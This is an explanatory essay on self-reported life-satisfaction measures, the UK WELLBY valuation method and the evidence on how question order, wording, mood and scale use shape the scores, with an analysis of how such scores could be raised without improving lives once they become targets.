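# Self-Reported Life Satisfaction as an Objective for Powerful Systems

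## What is a life-satisfaction score, and who wants to raise it?

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their own life, which most surveys ask them to rate from 0 to 10. It is one part of subjective wellbeing, which covers how people say they judge and feel about their lives. Statistical offices publish average life-satisfaction scores next to figures for output and employment. Economists have estimated the monetary value of a one-point rise, some charities use the score to compare their work, and researchers at Oxford are studying how to make algorithms optimise for wellbeing. Whether the score is suited to these uses depends on how people choose their number.

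### The instruments

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The question is one of four that the ONS has asked since 2011, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists all four. The national average was 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 7.7 in the same quarter of 2019, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

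The Cantril ladder asks for a similar judgment without mentioning satisfaction. The interviewer asks people to picture a ladder whose steps run from 0 up to 10. The top stands for the "best possible life" they could have, and the bottom for the worst. People then say which step they feel they are on at the moment. The World Happiness Report, published annually by Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre and several partners, ranks countries by the answers to this question.

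Psychologists often prefer several questions to one. Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. People rate their agreement with each of its five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | What the respondent has to weigh |
|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." | Life against a personal standard |
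| "The conditions of my life are excellent." | Present circumstances |
| "I am satisfied with my life." | The overall judgment itself |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life." | Past success in getting what one wanted |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." | Regret |

The five marks add up to a total between 5 and 35. On the scoring sheet in UConn's *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), 20 counts as neutral, 31 or above as extremely satisfied, and 9 or below as extremely dissatisfied.

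All three instruments ask people to assess their lives as a whole. Measures of affect ask instead about pleasant and unpleasant feelings as they occur from day to day or moment to moment. Two of the four ONS questions ask how happy and how anxious the person felt yesterday, and Gallup's interviewers ask whether people felt enjoyment or worry during much of the previous day. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at many moments, typically by phone, to record how they feel right then. The two kinds of measure can give different results. A parent with a newborn might record exhaustion and irritation all week and still rate life as a whole at 9 on Sunday.

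The World Happiness Report team ranks countries by people's overall judgments of their lives because, it says, daily emotions mostly follow the events of the day, while life evaluations follow the circumstances of a life and differ more between countries. This is a reasonable case for using evaluations rather than emotions, but it does not settle which evaluation question to ask, and the choice matters. In an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, described by Lund University, August Nilsson and colleagues found that the ladder question often made people think of wealth and power. When the researchers changed "best possible life" to "most harmonious life", people thought less about wealth and power.

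The differences also show up in country rankings. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) uses data from the Global Flourishing Study, in which the same people in 22 countries answered both the ladder and a life-satisfaction question. The correlation between the two rankings was just under 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order. Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. But in the Gallup World Poll, which for a few years also included both questions for the same people, the correlation was 0.92, so wording alone cannot explain the lower figure. More reassuringly, the paper finds that the links between life circumstances and people's answers look steadier than the rankings do.

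### From a statistic to a unit of account

The UK government has gone unusually far in using life-satisfaction scores to guide its spending. HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, includes a method called wellbeing valuation. Analysts look for statistical relationships between things such as parks or jobs and people's answers to the life-satisfaction question, rather than asking people how much those things have improved their lives. They then use these relationships to estimate what a new project would do.

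The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. In its 2021 guidance, the Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to its background paper, the lower figure stays as close as possible to the value the Treasury already placed on a year of life in full health, and the upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction. *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025), a London School of Economics (LSE) policy brief, gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The Treasury has not replaced its own guidance. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether an update was coming, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 guidance and announced nothing new (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing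 Guidance*, 2026).

If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, each participant gains 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200 at the 2021 value before discounting for time. This calculation assumes that a move from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a move from 7 to 8, and that one point is worth the same to everybody. The Unjournal summarises evidence that people use the scale differently, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

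The Treasury illustrates the method with a study for the water company Anglian Water. Researchers matched survey answers to flood records and estimated how much each kind of flood lowered life satisfaction. In its guidance, the Treasury applies the WELLBY value to those effects and puts the harm from sewer flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. A conventional survey, which asked customers about reducing the risk of a flood most of them had never experienced, produced £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the gap may partly reflect the difference between living through a flood and imagining one, though the researchers warned that factors missing from the data could be affecting their estimates.

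A 2022 UK government strategy document valued raising the bottom quarter of places to the UK average at between £57 billion and £92 billion, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) notes that New Zealand's Treasury includes WELLBYs in its standard tool for budget proposals. Neither country bases decisions on WELLBYs alone. British officials must also weigh a project's stated objectives, risks, public cost, effects on different groups, and benefits they cannot put a monetary value on. An LSE project on government decision making goes further and defines the value of a policy as citizens' wellbeing, measured by their reported life satisfaction.

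Charities can use the same unit to compare very different programmes. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, compares international organisations by their effect on subjective wellbeing, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre. In a briefing on the National Academy for Social Prescribing's website, Involve Kent, which links patients to community activities, puts its cost at £718 per WELLBY. The briefing also lists £165 for parkrun, the free weekly runs, and about £2,500 for extra health-service spending. A funder who took these figures at face value would move money towards the options with the lowest cost per WELLBY.

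National governments want a high score partly for their reputation. Finland came first in the 2026 World Happiness Report for a record ninth year in a row, with an average of 7.764 (Workplace Insight, 2026). A higher score may also win governments votes. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) uses data from 1996 to 2025 and finds that higher wellbeing raises the governing side's share of the vote, beyond the effect of the economy. If that is right, a government has a reason to want a higher score even if it does not care how the rise comes about.

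AI systems could also be designed to raise wellbeing. One of the four research streams in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *Annual Report 26* (2026) includes the question of "how to best code for optimising wellbeing in algorithms" for human-centred AI, an aim that was already in its *Annual Report 2023*. The same stream covers working hours and how companies use AI. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, part of an online textbook, describes a more ambitious design, an AI system with a "general purpose wellbeing function" that scores every available action by its effect on human wellbeing. Early versions exist for narrow domains. Researchers trained one on people's ratings of how pleasant written scenarios were, and it gave −4.6 to diverting a train so that it hits one person and −7.9 to letting it hit three. These scores are predictions of how people would react to a described scene, not life-satisfaction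 scores, but a designer could use an average from a life-satisfaction survey instead.

### Why the score is attractive

These users have sensible reasons for choosing the question. It takes seconds to ask, and Gallup needs only about 1,000 people per country per year to support a worldwide ranking (the World Happiness Report pools three years of answers to make the averages more stable). Somebody has to choose the weights for a wellbeing index built from income, schooling and life expectancy, whereas people answering the ladder question do the weighing themselves, whatever their culture or priorities. The World Happiness Report calls the question "democratic" for that reason.

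The score also reflects things that income doesn't measure. Unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work by more than their lower income can explain, so an analyst who counted only lost wages would understate the harm of unemployment. Six features of people's lives account for more than three-quarters of the variation in national average scores across countries and years: having someone to count on, income per head, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and freedom from corruption. These are correlations, and some of the six come from the same respondents as the scores, so cheerful people might report both higher satisfaction and more support. To check for this, researchers split the samples and used one half's answers to explain the other half's scores, and the effects shrank by only 2 to 3 per cent.

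When researchers collect life-satisfaction scores to learn how people are doing, a higher score is decent evidence of better lives. It is harder to tell what a higher score means when somebody is trying to raise it.

### Two steps, six routes

Researchers call the process that turns a person's view of their life into a number on a survey scale the reporting function. It helps to split it into two steps. The person first judges their life, and then chooses a number to express the judgment. With the average added at the end, the whole chain looks like this:

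- judgment = J(life, standards, mood and memory, question)
- answer = R(judgment, use of the scale, question, expected consequences of answering)
- published score = the average answer among the people counted

The question appears twice because it can affect both what people think about, as the ladder experiment showed, and the number they pick. A determined enough actor could change any term in the chain, so there are six ways to raise the average.

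1. **Improve lives.** Find people work, treat their illnesses, stop the sewers flooding. This is the route everyone has in mind.
2. **Change the question or its setting.** African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll on nearly the same life-satisfaction question. Since the survey years did not always match, part of the gap may be real change. Even so, it is more than twice the 0.7-point drop that typically goes with losing a job or a spouse.
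3. **Change the standards or scale people use.** Someone who comes to expect less may judge the same life more kindly, and someone who learns to call a decent life an 8 will report a higher number with no change of view at all.
4. **Change what is safe or rewarding to say.** A respondent who fears that a low answer will reach an employer or an official has a reason to give a high one.
5. **Change mood or memory directly.** A drug might lift the judgment while leaving its subject matter alone, and so might a well-timed pleasant experience just before the interview.
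6. **Change who is counted.** If nine people answer 8 and one answers 2, the average is 7.4. Leave out the unhappy one and it is 8.0.

The last route does not require bad intent. Bahl points out that the WELLBY relies on a question unsuitable for children under 10, which excludes about 11 per cent of the UK population. The ONS warns that some of its household surveys may not represent people in communal establishments, such as care homes and prisons.

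A score can also rise for more than one reason at once. A course of therapy might improve someone's life and change the standards they judge it by, and even they may not know which of the two raised their score more.

### When the score becomes the target

An optimizer is any person, institution or machine that searches for ways to raise a given score. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about. Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

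If an office hands out fitness trackers, the step count may be a good proxy for exercise for the first few months, because people who walk more record more steps. If the company then offers a holiday to whoever logs the most steps, some employees may walk further, while another clips the tracker to a dog. The tracker counts as accurately as before, but employees now have a reason to look for any way to add steps, and exercise is only one of them.

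So far, there has been little or no pressure to raise life-satisfaction scores for their own sake. Most of the variation that researchers have studied arose without anyone trying to produce high answers, and the good correlations with health and friendship were found under those conditions. An optimizer would compare the six routes to a higher score by the time and money needed per point, and improving lives is often slow and expensive.

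Policy analysts usually demand strong causal evidence, and the Treasury places most confidence in well-designed randomised trials. A good trial will reveal whether scores were higher after a programme only because happier people signed up for it. But a trial showing that a programme raised scores doesn't show how it did so. The programme may have found people jobs or lowered their expectations, and telling which requires further evidence about their lives.

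## How much does an answer reflect the person's life, and how much the moment of asking?

People asked how satisfied they are with their lives usually give a number within seconds. Psychologists have two main accounts of how they arrive at it. In one, people already know roughly how happy they are and recall the answer, as they would their height. In the other, they have no stored answer, so they form one when asked from whatever comes to mind. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* also considers a third possibility, that people assess each area of their lives and combine the results, though a phone interview leaves little time for that.

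Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack developed the second account, which psychologists call the judgment model. In *Reports of subjective well-being*, they describe how a passing mood can override other information about someone's life, and how the same event can raise or lower satisfaction depending on how the person uses it. For example, remembering a year in Rome might raise someone's satisfaction if they count it as part of their life, but lower it if they compare the present with it.

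If people build their answer from whatever is on their minds, someone who wants a higher score can raise it by choosing what they think about just beforehand, without changing their lives. An interviewer can do little to change the answer if people instead retrieve a settled view.

### How steady are the answers?

The usual test is to ask the same people twice and correlate their answers. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, did this with 229 working women in Texas, who answered on two Thursdays two weeks apart. The life satisfaction question offered four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59, compared with 0.96 for household income and 0.98 for years of education.

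To interpret the figure, Krueger and Schkade treat each answer as the person's true satisfaction plus a random error, y = y* + e. If true satisfaction stays the same over the fortnight, and the errors on the two days are unrelated and equally large on average, the correlation estimates

r = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e))

This is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. At 0.59, the other 41 per cent is noise.

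Other researchers have used very different intervals. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a study in which people answered the question at the start and end of an hour-long interview. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* covers a gap of about four weeks, and *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* covers six years.

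| Measure | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single question (Lucas) | One hour | 0.62 |
| Single question (Krueger and Schkade) | Two weeks | 0.59 |
| Single questions (*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*) | 27 days on average | About 0.67 |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale, five statements (*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*) | 27 days on average | About 0.80 |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale, five statements (*Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*) | Six years | 0.66 |

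Answers to single questions are about as inconsistent when the question is repeated after an hour as after a month. Hardly anybody's life changes in an hour, so most of the inconsistency must come from the act of answering. The five-statement scale is more consistent because errors on the separate statements partly cancel out. Its correlation of 0.66 after six years means that the answers reflect something lasting. Part of that could be a habit of choosing high or low numbers, which a retest can't distinguish from a lasting difference in how people's lives are going.

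The researchers also had ratings that the people in the hour-long interview had given over the previous six years. The first and last ratings of the hour matched those older ratings equally well, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.50. The questions in between seemed to have no major effect on the final rating, so although the answers varied, the interview did not appear to push them in one direction.

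Random error of this kind has little effect on averages. If the error in one person's answer is typically 1.3 points, the error in the average of 1,000 people's answers is about 0.04 points. Krueger and Schkade conclude that the measures are probably good enough for much of the research that uses them, particularly for comparing groups.

However, an answer can be steady without being retrieved from memory. Someone who works it out afresh each time from their marriage, job and health will give nearly the same number as long as those stay the same. Retest correlations also don't reveal an influence that shifts everyone's answer equally. If an interviewer did something that added half a point to every answer in the second round, the average would rise by half a point but the correlation would not change.

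### Do the answers predict what people do?

If people mostly made up their ratings on the spot, those ratings should be poor predictors of what they do a year later. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested this with surveys that follow the same people over many years in Germany, the UK and Australia. It checked whether people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health in one year predicted whether they would change jobs, move house, separate or go into hospital by the next.

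In all three countries, people who gave lower numbers were more likely to leave, and the relationship was roughly linear. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with their own average over the years, so it can't be explained by some people being permanently gloomy and also changing jobs a lot.

They then set the single satisfaction number against a whole group of facts, including income, employment status, education and number of children. The number predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly by thin margins. For job changes in Germany, the model with the satisfaction number explained 10.3 per cent of the variation and the model with the facts 9.0 per cent. For house moves in Australia the facts won, by 22.0 to 19.5. (Both models also allowed for age, survey year and fixed differences between individuals, so the gap between the two figures tells more than either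 figure alone.)

These answers are about parts of a life, such as a flat, which people may find easier to judge than life as a whole. On life as a whole, Lucas cites a study in which low life satisfaction predicted suicidal behaviour, and a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of their own wellbeing correlated at 0.42 with ratings from others who knew them. This moderate correlation is hard to explain if the answers mostly reflect the mood of the moment.

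Satisfaction scores help predict what people will do, which supports using them as a measure much more than as a target. An employee who rates their job 3 is more likely to quit than one who rates it 8. If the employer rearranges the staff survey so that the unhappy employee answers 5, that employee still has just as much reason to quit.

### Sunshine and mood

The most famous evidence for the judgment model comes from a weather experiment, one of two that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the other, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event, and those who wrote about a happy event rated their lives much higher. In the weather experiment, a research assistant interviewed 84 University of Illinois students by phone, either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell in spring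 or on two days in a rainy period. With each student, she either said nothing about the weather, mentioned it in passing, or said that the researchers were interested in it.

In Schwarz and Clore's phone survey, students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only when the caller hadn't drawn attention to the weather. They argue that people use their current mood as a shortcut for judging how life is going, and stop relying on it once they notice that the rain may be causing it.

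*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, puts the difference between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn points out that the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is about 1.5 points on the same scale. The experiment also had about 14 students in each of its six combinations of weather and opening remark.

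Studies with much larger samples have not reproduced the result. Lucas and Lawless matched weather records to the answers of about a million Americans and found no effect on life satisfaction, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season or that differed from the days before. Feddersen and colleagues did the same with 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey and reported slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days, but a sample of that size can pick up differences too small to matter, and Simonsohn describes the effect as "basically zero". *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a review, still repeats the original claim without mentioning the failed replications, and cites a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz in support.

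Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about mistaking a mood for a judgment, not about weather, and that the big surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair point. The surveys are evidence against the influence of weather, but not against the influence of mood. Experiments that change people's moods directly are a better test of that.

Yap and colleagues ran nine of these experiments, with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most showed no statistically significant effect on life satisfaction. The combined difference between the mood conditions was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the original work. The earlier experiments averaged 11 people per group and typically reported differences of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. As Lucas notes, these are at least as large as the effects such procedures usually have on mood itself. That is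 hard to believe, because the procedure is supposed to affect satisfaction only through mood.

Evidence from other settings fits the smaller figure. Eid and Diener measured people's mood and life satisfaction several times over three months, and found that mood varied considerably while satisfaction did not. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports experiments in which researchers put people in good or bad moods and asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all, except possibly those about job satisfaction.

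A difference of 0.15 standard deviations would be roughly 0.2 points in the Australian survey, where one standard deviation was about 1.5 points. A psychologist may reasonably treat that as negligible, but it is nearly a third of the drop that typically goes with losing a job. The true difference may well be smaller, and it is between people in good moods and people in bad ones, so cheering up somebody in an ordinary mood would presumably add less. These moods were brief, so the figure doesn't cover drugs or brain stimulation that change mood for months.

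### The questions that come first

Survey designers choose the order of questions, which can affect how people rate their lives. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked respondents about their dating life and about their life in general. The two answers correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question came first, according to *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*. People who had just thought about dating seemed to treat it as a large part of how their life was going.

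Schimmack and Oishi tried to replicate the finding but did not find the large differences. They also pooled the existing studies and found that most showed only small effects of order. They argue that small effects are to be expected. People who care about their relationships or health already have them in mind, so a reminder adds nothing. People who see no connection between their local bus service and their satisfaction with life will leave it out even if the interviewer has just mentioned it.

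The argument is plausible, but evidence from a survey that included political questions counts against it. In January 2008, the pollster Gallup began phoning 1,000 Americans a day to ask about their wellbeing, starting with the Cantril ladder. Because it was an election year, Gallup asked its political questions first, just before the ladder. Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* used the data to study the crash of 2008 and found some very odd movements in the ladder scores. The largest change in three years was a jump on 6 April 2009. An improvement of that size would normally require income per head to more than double, and nothing in the day's news could explain it.

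The political questions in Gallup's survey were the cause. From 6 January 2009, Gallup asked them of only a randomly chosen half of its respondents, and that half placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower on the ladder than the other half. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, when Gallup asked neither half any political questions, the gap shrank to 0.15. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much as the political questions did.

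On 6 April, Gallup began asking "Are you satisfied or dissatisfied with your personal life today?" between the political questions and the ladder. The difference between the two halves' average ratings fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. Later that year, Gallup dropped the question about the way things were going in the US, keeping only the one about approval of the president, and the averages became indistinguishable.

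The political questions distorted Gallup's survey results. In the raw figures, Americans appeared to have more than recovered from the crisis by the spring of 2009. After correcting for the political questions, Deaton estimates that they still hadn't regained their January 2008 level by the end of 2010. Gallup revised its 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans classed as "thriving" from 45.1 to 48.9 per cent, though it says the broad trend stayed the same.

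The political questions also affected answers later in the interview. People who had answered them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though about 16 other questions, most of them about health, separated that question from the ladder. They were slightly more likely to say they had felt stress the day before, but their reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness did not differ significantly.

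Deaton's explanation is that people dislike politics so much that thinking about it makes them view their own lives more negatively. Deaton and Stone (2016) later found, in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. The effect seems to depend less on the subject of the question than on whether a person likes what it brings to mind.

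Lucas writes that the added question eliminated the effect "very easily", whereas Deaton and Stone describe context effects as "not easily removed" and found that they changed which groups ranked highest. Both descriptions could be true, because an average can return to its old level while some groups remain above where they would have been without the context effects and others below.

*The effect of question order on outcomes*, a randomised trial with people looking online for help with their drinking, shows a similar effect outside politics. Respondents who first answered questions about the harm their drinking had caused reported a lower quality of life, by 0.7 to 1.0 points depending on how the researchers handled missing answers. Questions about how much they drank had no clear effect. Many surveys could contain a similar sequence that nobody has tested.

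### The wording of the question

The life question itself can also steer people's thoughts, as the Lund experiment on the ladder's wording showed. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Each participant answered either the original question or one of four variants. One variant left out the ladder, and another also left out the words "bottom" and "top". The other two replaced the best possible life with the happiest or the most harmonious one. After rating their lives, people described in a few words what the two ends of the scale meant to them, and said which level they would like to be at.

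With the original question, 17.3 per cent of the words people used to describe the top of the scale came from standard lists of words about power and money. The share was 6 percentage points lower without the ladder, about 10 points lower without "bottom" and "top" as well, and 12 points lower in the harmony version. People who didn't see the ladder still mentioned money, but they wrote more about security and comfort than about being rich.

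The comparison between the original version and the one without a ladder is the most reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two on the same evening. They collected answers to the other three versions a month later from different people, so the larger differences found with those versions could partly come from the change of sample, although the groups were similar in age, sex and social status.

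The wording also changed how closely people's ratings followed their sense of social rank. The association between the rating and where people placed themselves in society was 0.54 for the original ladder, 0.43 without the ladder and 0.35 for harmony, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main results do not include a rise or fall in people's ratings of their own lives, so the experiment is better evidence about what the ladder measures than about how to raise the ratings.

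Fewer than a third of the people who saw the ladder wanted to be at 10, even though the question defines 10 as the best possible life for them. On average they wanted to be at 8.4, compared with 8.9 for people who didn't see a ladder. A majority did not choose 10 in any of the five versions. Nilsson and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Anyone who tried to bring every respondent up to 10 would be aiming higher than most of them said they wanted.

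Vague wording can also lead people to rate something other than their own lives. Many surveys include the question "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days?", with answers from "very happy" to "not too happy". Husser and Fernandez ran five representative survey experiments on this question and concluded that the answers are far more likely to reflect satisfaction with the state of the world than with one's own life. If a government used the question as a target, a run of good news might raise its score more than anything it did for its citizens.

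### What could the people running the survey use?

Neither account fits the evidence perfectly. People's answers are too steady, and predict too much, to be inventions of the moment, but asking a few questions about politics first can move a national average further than a financial crisis did. People probably do build their answers when asked, mostly from things that are always on their minds, and other things can interfere with the process at a few points.

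Picking a good day for the interviews would do little to raise life satisfaction scores. The weather barely matters, and Deaton found that average ladder scores were almost the same on every day of the week. Measures of affect are easier to shift by choosing the day, since Americans reported more enjoyment and less stress at weekends. Putting each respondent in a good mood might add a fraction of a point to life satisfaction scores, but somebody would have to do it for every respondent in every round.

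Suppose a statistical office has been asking about politics just before life satisfaction, and the effect is as large as it was on Gallup's ladder. Moving the political questions to the end would cost almost nothing and raise the average by 0.6 points. At the UK Treasury's 2021 value of £13,000 per WELLBY, that would count as a gain of £7,800 per person per year. The office would also have a good scientific reason for the change, since the new order gives a better measurement. It could make this gain only once, but that might be enough for a government that needed to show progress before an election.

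Besides removing unpleasant topics, a more determined office could tailor the opening question to each respondent. Deaton and Stone's results suggest that an opening question can raise some people's answers and lower others'. With enough information about respondents, the office could first ask supporters of the government about its record and everybody else about their grandchildren. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would raise the average, and Schimmack and Oishi's results are a reason to expect less from the question about grandchildren, because most grandparents already have them in mind.

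The choice of wording has a slower effect. If ladder scores follow people's sense of rank more closely than answers about harmony do, an institution good at raising incomes will look better on the ladder, while one good at reducing loneliness may look better on the harmony question. Each institution could sincerely argue for the question that favors it.

Gallup put the political questions first because it needed good election polling, not to make Americans look unhappy. It learned the size of their effect only because it later removed them for a random half of its respondents. If it had removed them for everybody on the same day, the published score would simply have gone up.

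## Do people mean the same thing by the same number?

Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their lives 7, and a year later Anna rates hers 8. An analyst who averages these answers, or puts a price on Anna's extra point, makes three assumptions about the numbers:

- The steps are equal. A one-point rise is the same size anywhere on the scale.
- People are comparable. Anna's 7 stands for the same level of satisfaction as Ben's 7.
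- Times are comparable. A 7 from Anna this year stands for the same level as a 7 from her last year.

Any one of these could be false while the other two are true. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out that if the numbers gave only a ranking, nobody could meaningfully average them or calculate how much a policy adds to total happiness. The WELLBY depends on both calculations.

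### Can ordered answers rank two groups?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that ordered answers alone can't establish which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose everyone in group A answers 7, while half of group B answers 4 and the other half answers 9. Group A has the higher average answer, 7 to 6.5. But the steps near the top of the scale may be bigger, so that answers of 4 and 7 stand for 4 and 7 units of satisfaction, while a 9 stands for 12. Group B then has the higher average satisfaction, 8 to 7, even though the answers and their ranking are the same.

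Statisticians often compare two groups by assuming that people's underlying satisfaction follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this assumption establishes which group ranks higher only if satisfaction varies by exactly the same amount in both. Otherwise, choosing a different curve can reverse the ranking. They tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions under which a ranking would hold without an assumption about the curve.

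Some rankings, however, hold whatever the size of the steps between numbers, and Kaiser and Vendrik derived a test for them in work that began with *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). For two groups, it amounts to comparing the share of each group at or below each number short of the top of the scale. If one group has the smaller share every time, it always ranks higher. Groups A and B fail this test because B has the larger share at or below 4 (half the group), but A has the larger share at or below 7 (all of the group).

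*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies more practically that researchers should ask how close the steps on the scale are to equal. If they are close enough, treating them as equal may make no practical difference.

### How uneven are the steps?

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this with 1,127 people in the US and the UK. Participants answered the ONS life satisfaction question and then saw a line with a marker for each number from 0 to 10. The markers for 0 and 10 were fixed, and the others started in random places. Participants moved these until the distances between markers matched how they had understood the scale when answering.

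The researchers then calculated how uneven each person's ten gaps were:

C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. The average was 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, after corrections for low effort and for people who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, mostly gave between 0.12 and 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this departure from equal gaps mild. But markers left in their random starting places would have given a C of only about 0.3 on average, so 0.17 is less close to equal gaps than it looks.

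They then reran the analyses in more than 80 economics papers, with over 40,000 estimates between them, and worked out how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn each result. For the wellbeing papers, they found:

| Result | If C is no more than about 0.20 | If the steps can be any size |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates whose sign could reverse | 25% | 60% |
| Significant main estimates that could lose significance | 15% | 24% |
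| Average effect of unemployment, as a multiple of the effect of log income | −2 to −5 | −1 to −10 |

The 25 per cent figure overstates how unreliable the published research is. About four-fifths of the estimates were for background variables, such as age and family size, and did not appear in the papers. Plausibly uneven steps reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates on which papers based their conclusions. Other survey measures have the same problem. In five leading economics journals, 41 per cent of wellbeing estimates could reverse if the steps can be any size, compared with 56 per cent for attitudes to risk and 58 per cent for trust.

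The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this with 1.2 million answers to the Cantril ladder in the US. If the ladder's steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With plausibly uneven steps, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000. An analyst can be confident that unemployment goes with lower satisfaction and still have little idea how much to spend on preventing it. Anyone allocating a budget by WELLBYs per pound is relying on these relative sizes.

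### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

These calculations assume that everyone uses the same scale, even if its steps are uneven. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, found that some people seem to reduce the scale's eleven numbers to three. Among about 93,000 Canadians aged 25 or over, the answers 0, 5 and 10 were all more common among people with less education. In a survey covering 72 countries, these answers were also more common among 15-year-olds with lower maths scores. People who are less comfortable with numbers probably make the question easier by considering only the bottom, middle and top.

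Rounding can even mean that a higher answer goes with lower average satisfaction. If someone whose satisfaction is about 8 rounds it up to 10, people who answer 10 could be less satisfied on average than people who answer 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no sign that people put the numbers in the wrong order, but this is compatible with rounding. Each person can use the numbers in the right order even if the averages are out of order when rounders and non-rounders are grouped together.

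Barrington-Leigh corrects for the rounding with a model of two kinds of respondent. If p is the chance that a person uses the full scale, then

P(answer k) = p × P(k, using the full scale) + (1 − p) × P(k, using only 0, 5 and 10)

The model estimates p from characteristics such as education, while also estimating what everyone would have answered on the full scale. Earlier studies had found, puzzlingly, that among people with equal incomes, extra education seemed to do little for life satisfaction or even to reduce it. Correcting for rounding overturned this finding in the data that Barrington-Leigh re-examined, because rounding had inflated the scores of people with less schooling.

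Anyone trying to raise scores could also take advantage of rounding. A man who uses only three numbers and is just short of switching from 5 to 10 might switch after a very small improvement in his life. If he stayed at 10 for a year, he would add 5 WELLBYs, worth £65,000 at the Treasury's 2021 value. In a large random sample, most rounders would not be close to switching and their scores would not change, which offsets the few big jumps. A programme that could choose its participants might look for people close to switching.

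### Rating a grey circle

Even people who use all eleven numbers may use them differently. One person might rarely go above 7, while another gives an ordinary week a 7. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) describe each person's habits with two numbers, a shifter for where the person centres the scale and a stretcher for how widely they spread their answers around that centre.

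To estimate them, the researchers used calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. The method works like this:

1. Respondents rate 33 aspects of their own wellbeing from 0 to 100, including life satisfaction.
2. They also answer 18 calibration questions on the same scale. Nine are visual, such as "How dark is this circle?" The other nine, called vignettes, briefly describe a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and ask people to rate it as if it were their own.
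3. The researchers average everyone's ratings of each calibration question to get a common scale.
4. They compare each person's 18 ratings with those averages. Someone who rates everything 10 points above average has a high shifter. Someone who rates dark circles as very dark and pale ones as very pale has a large stretcher.
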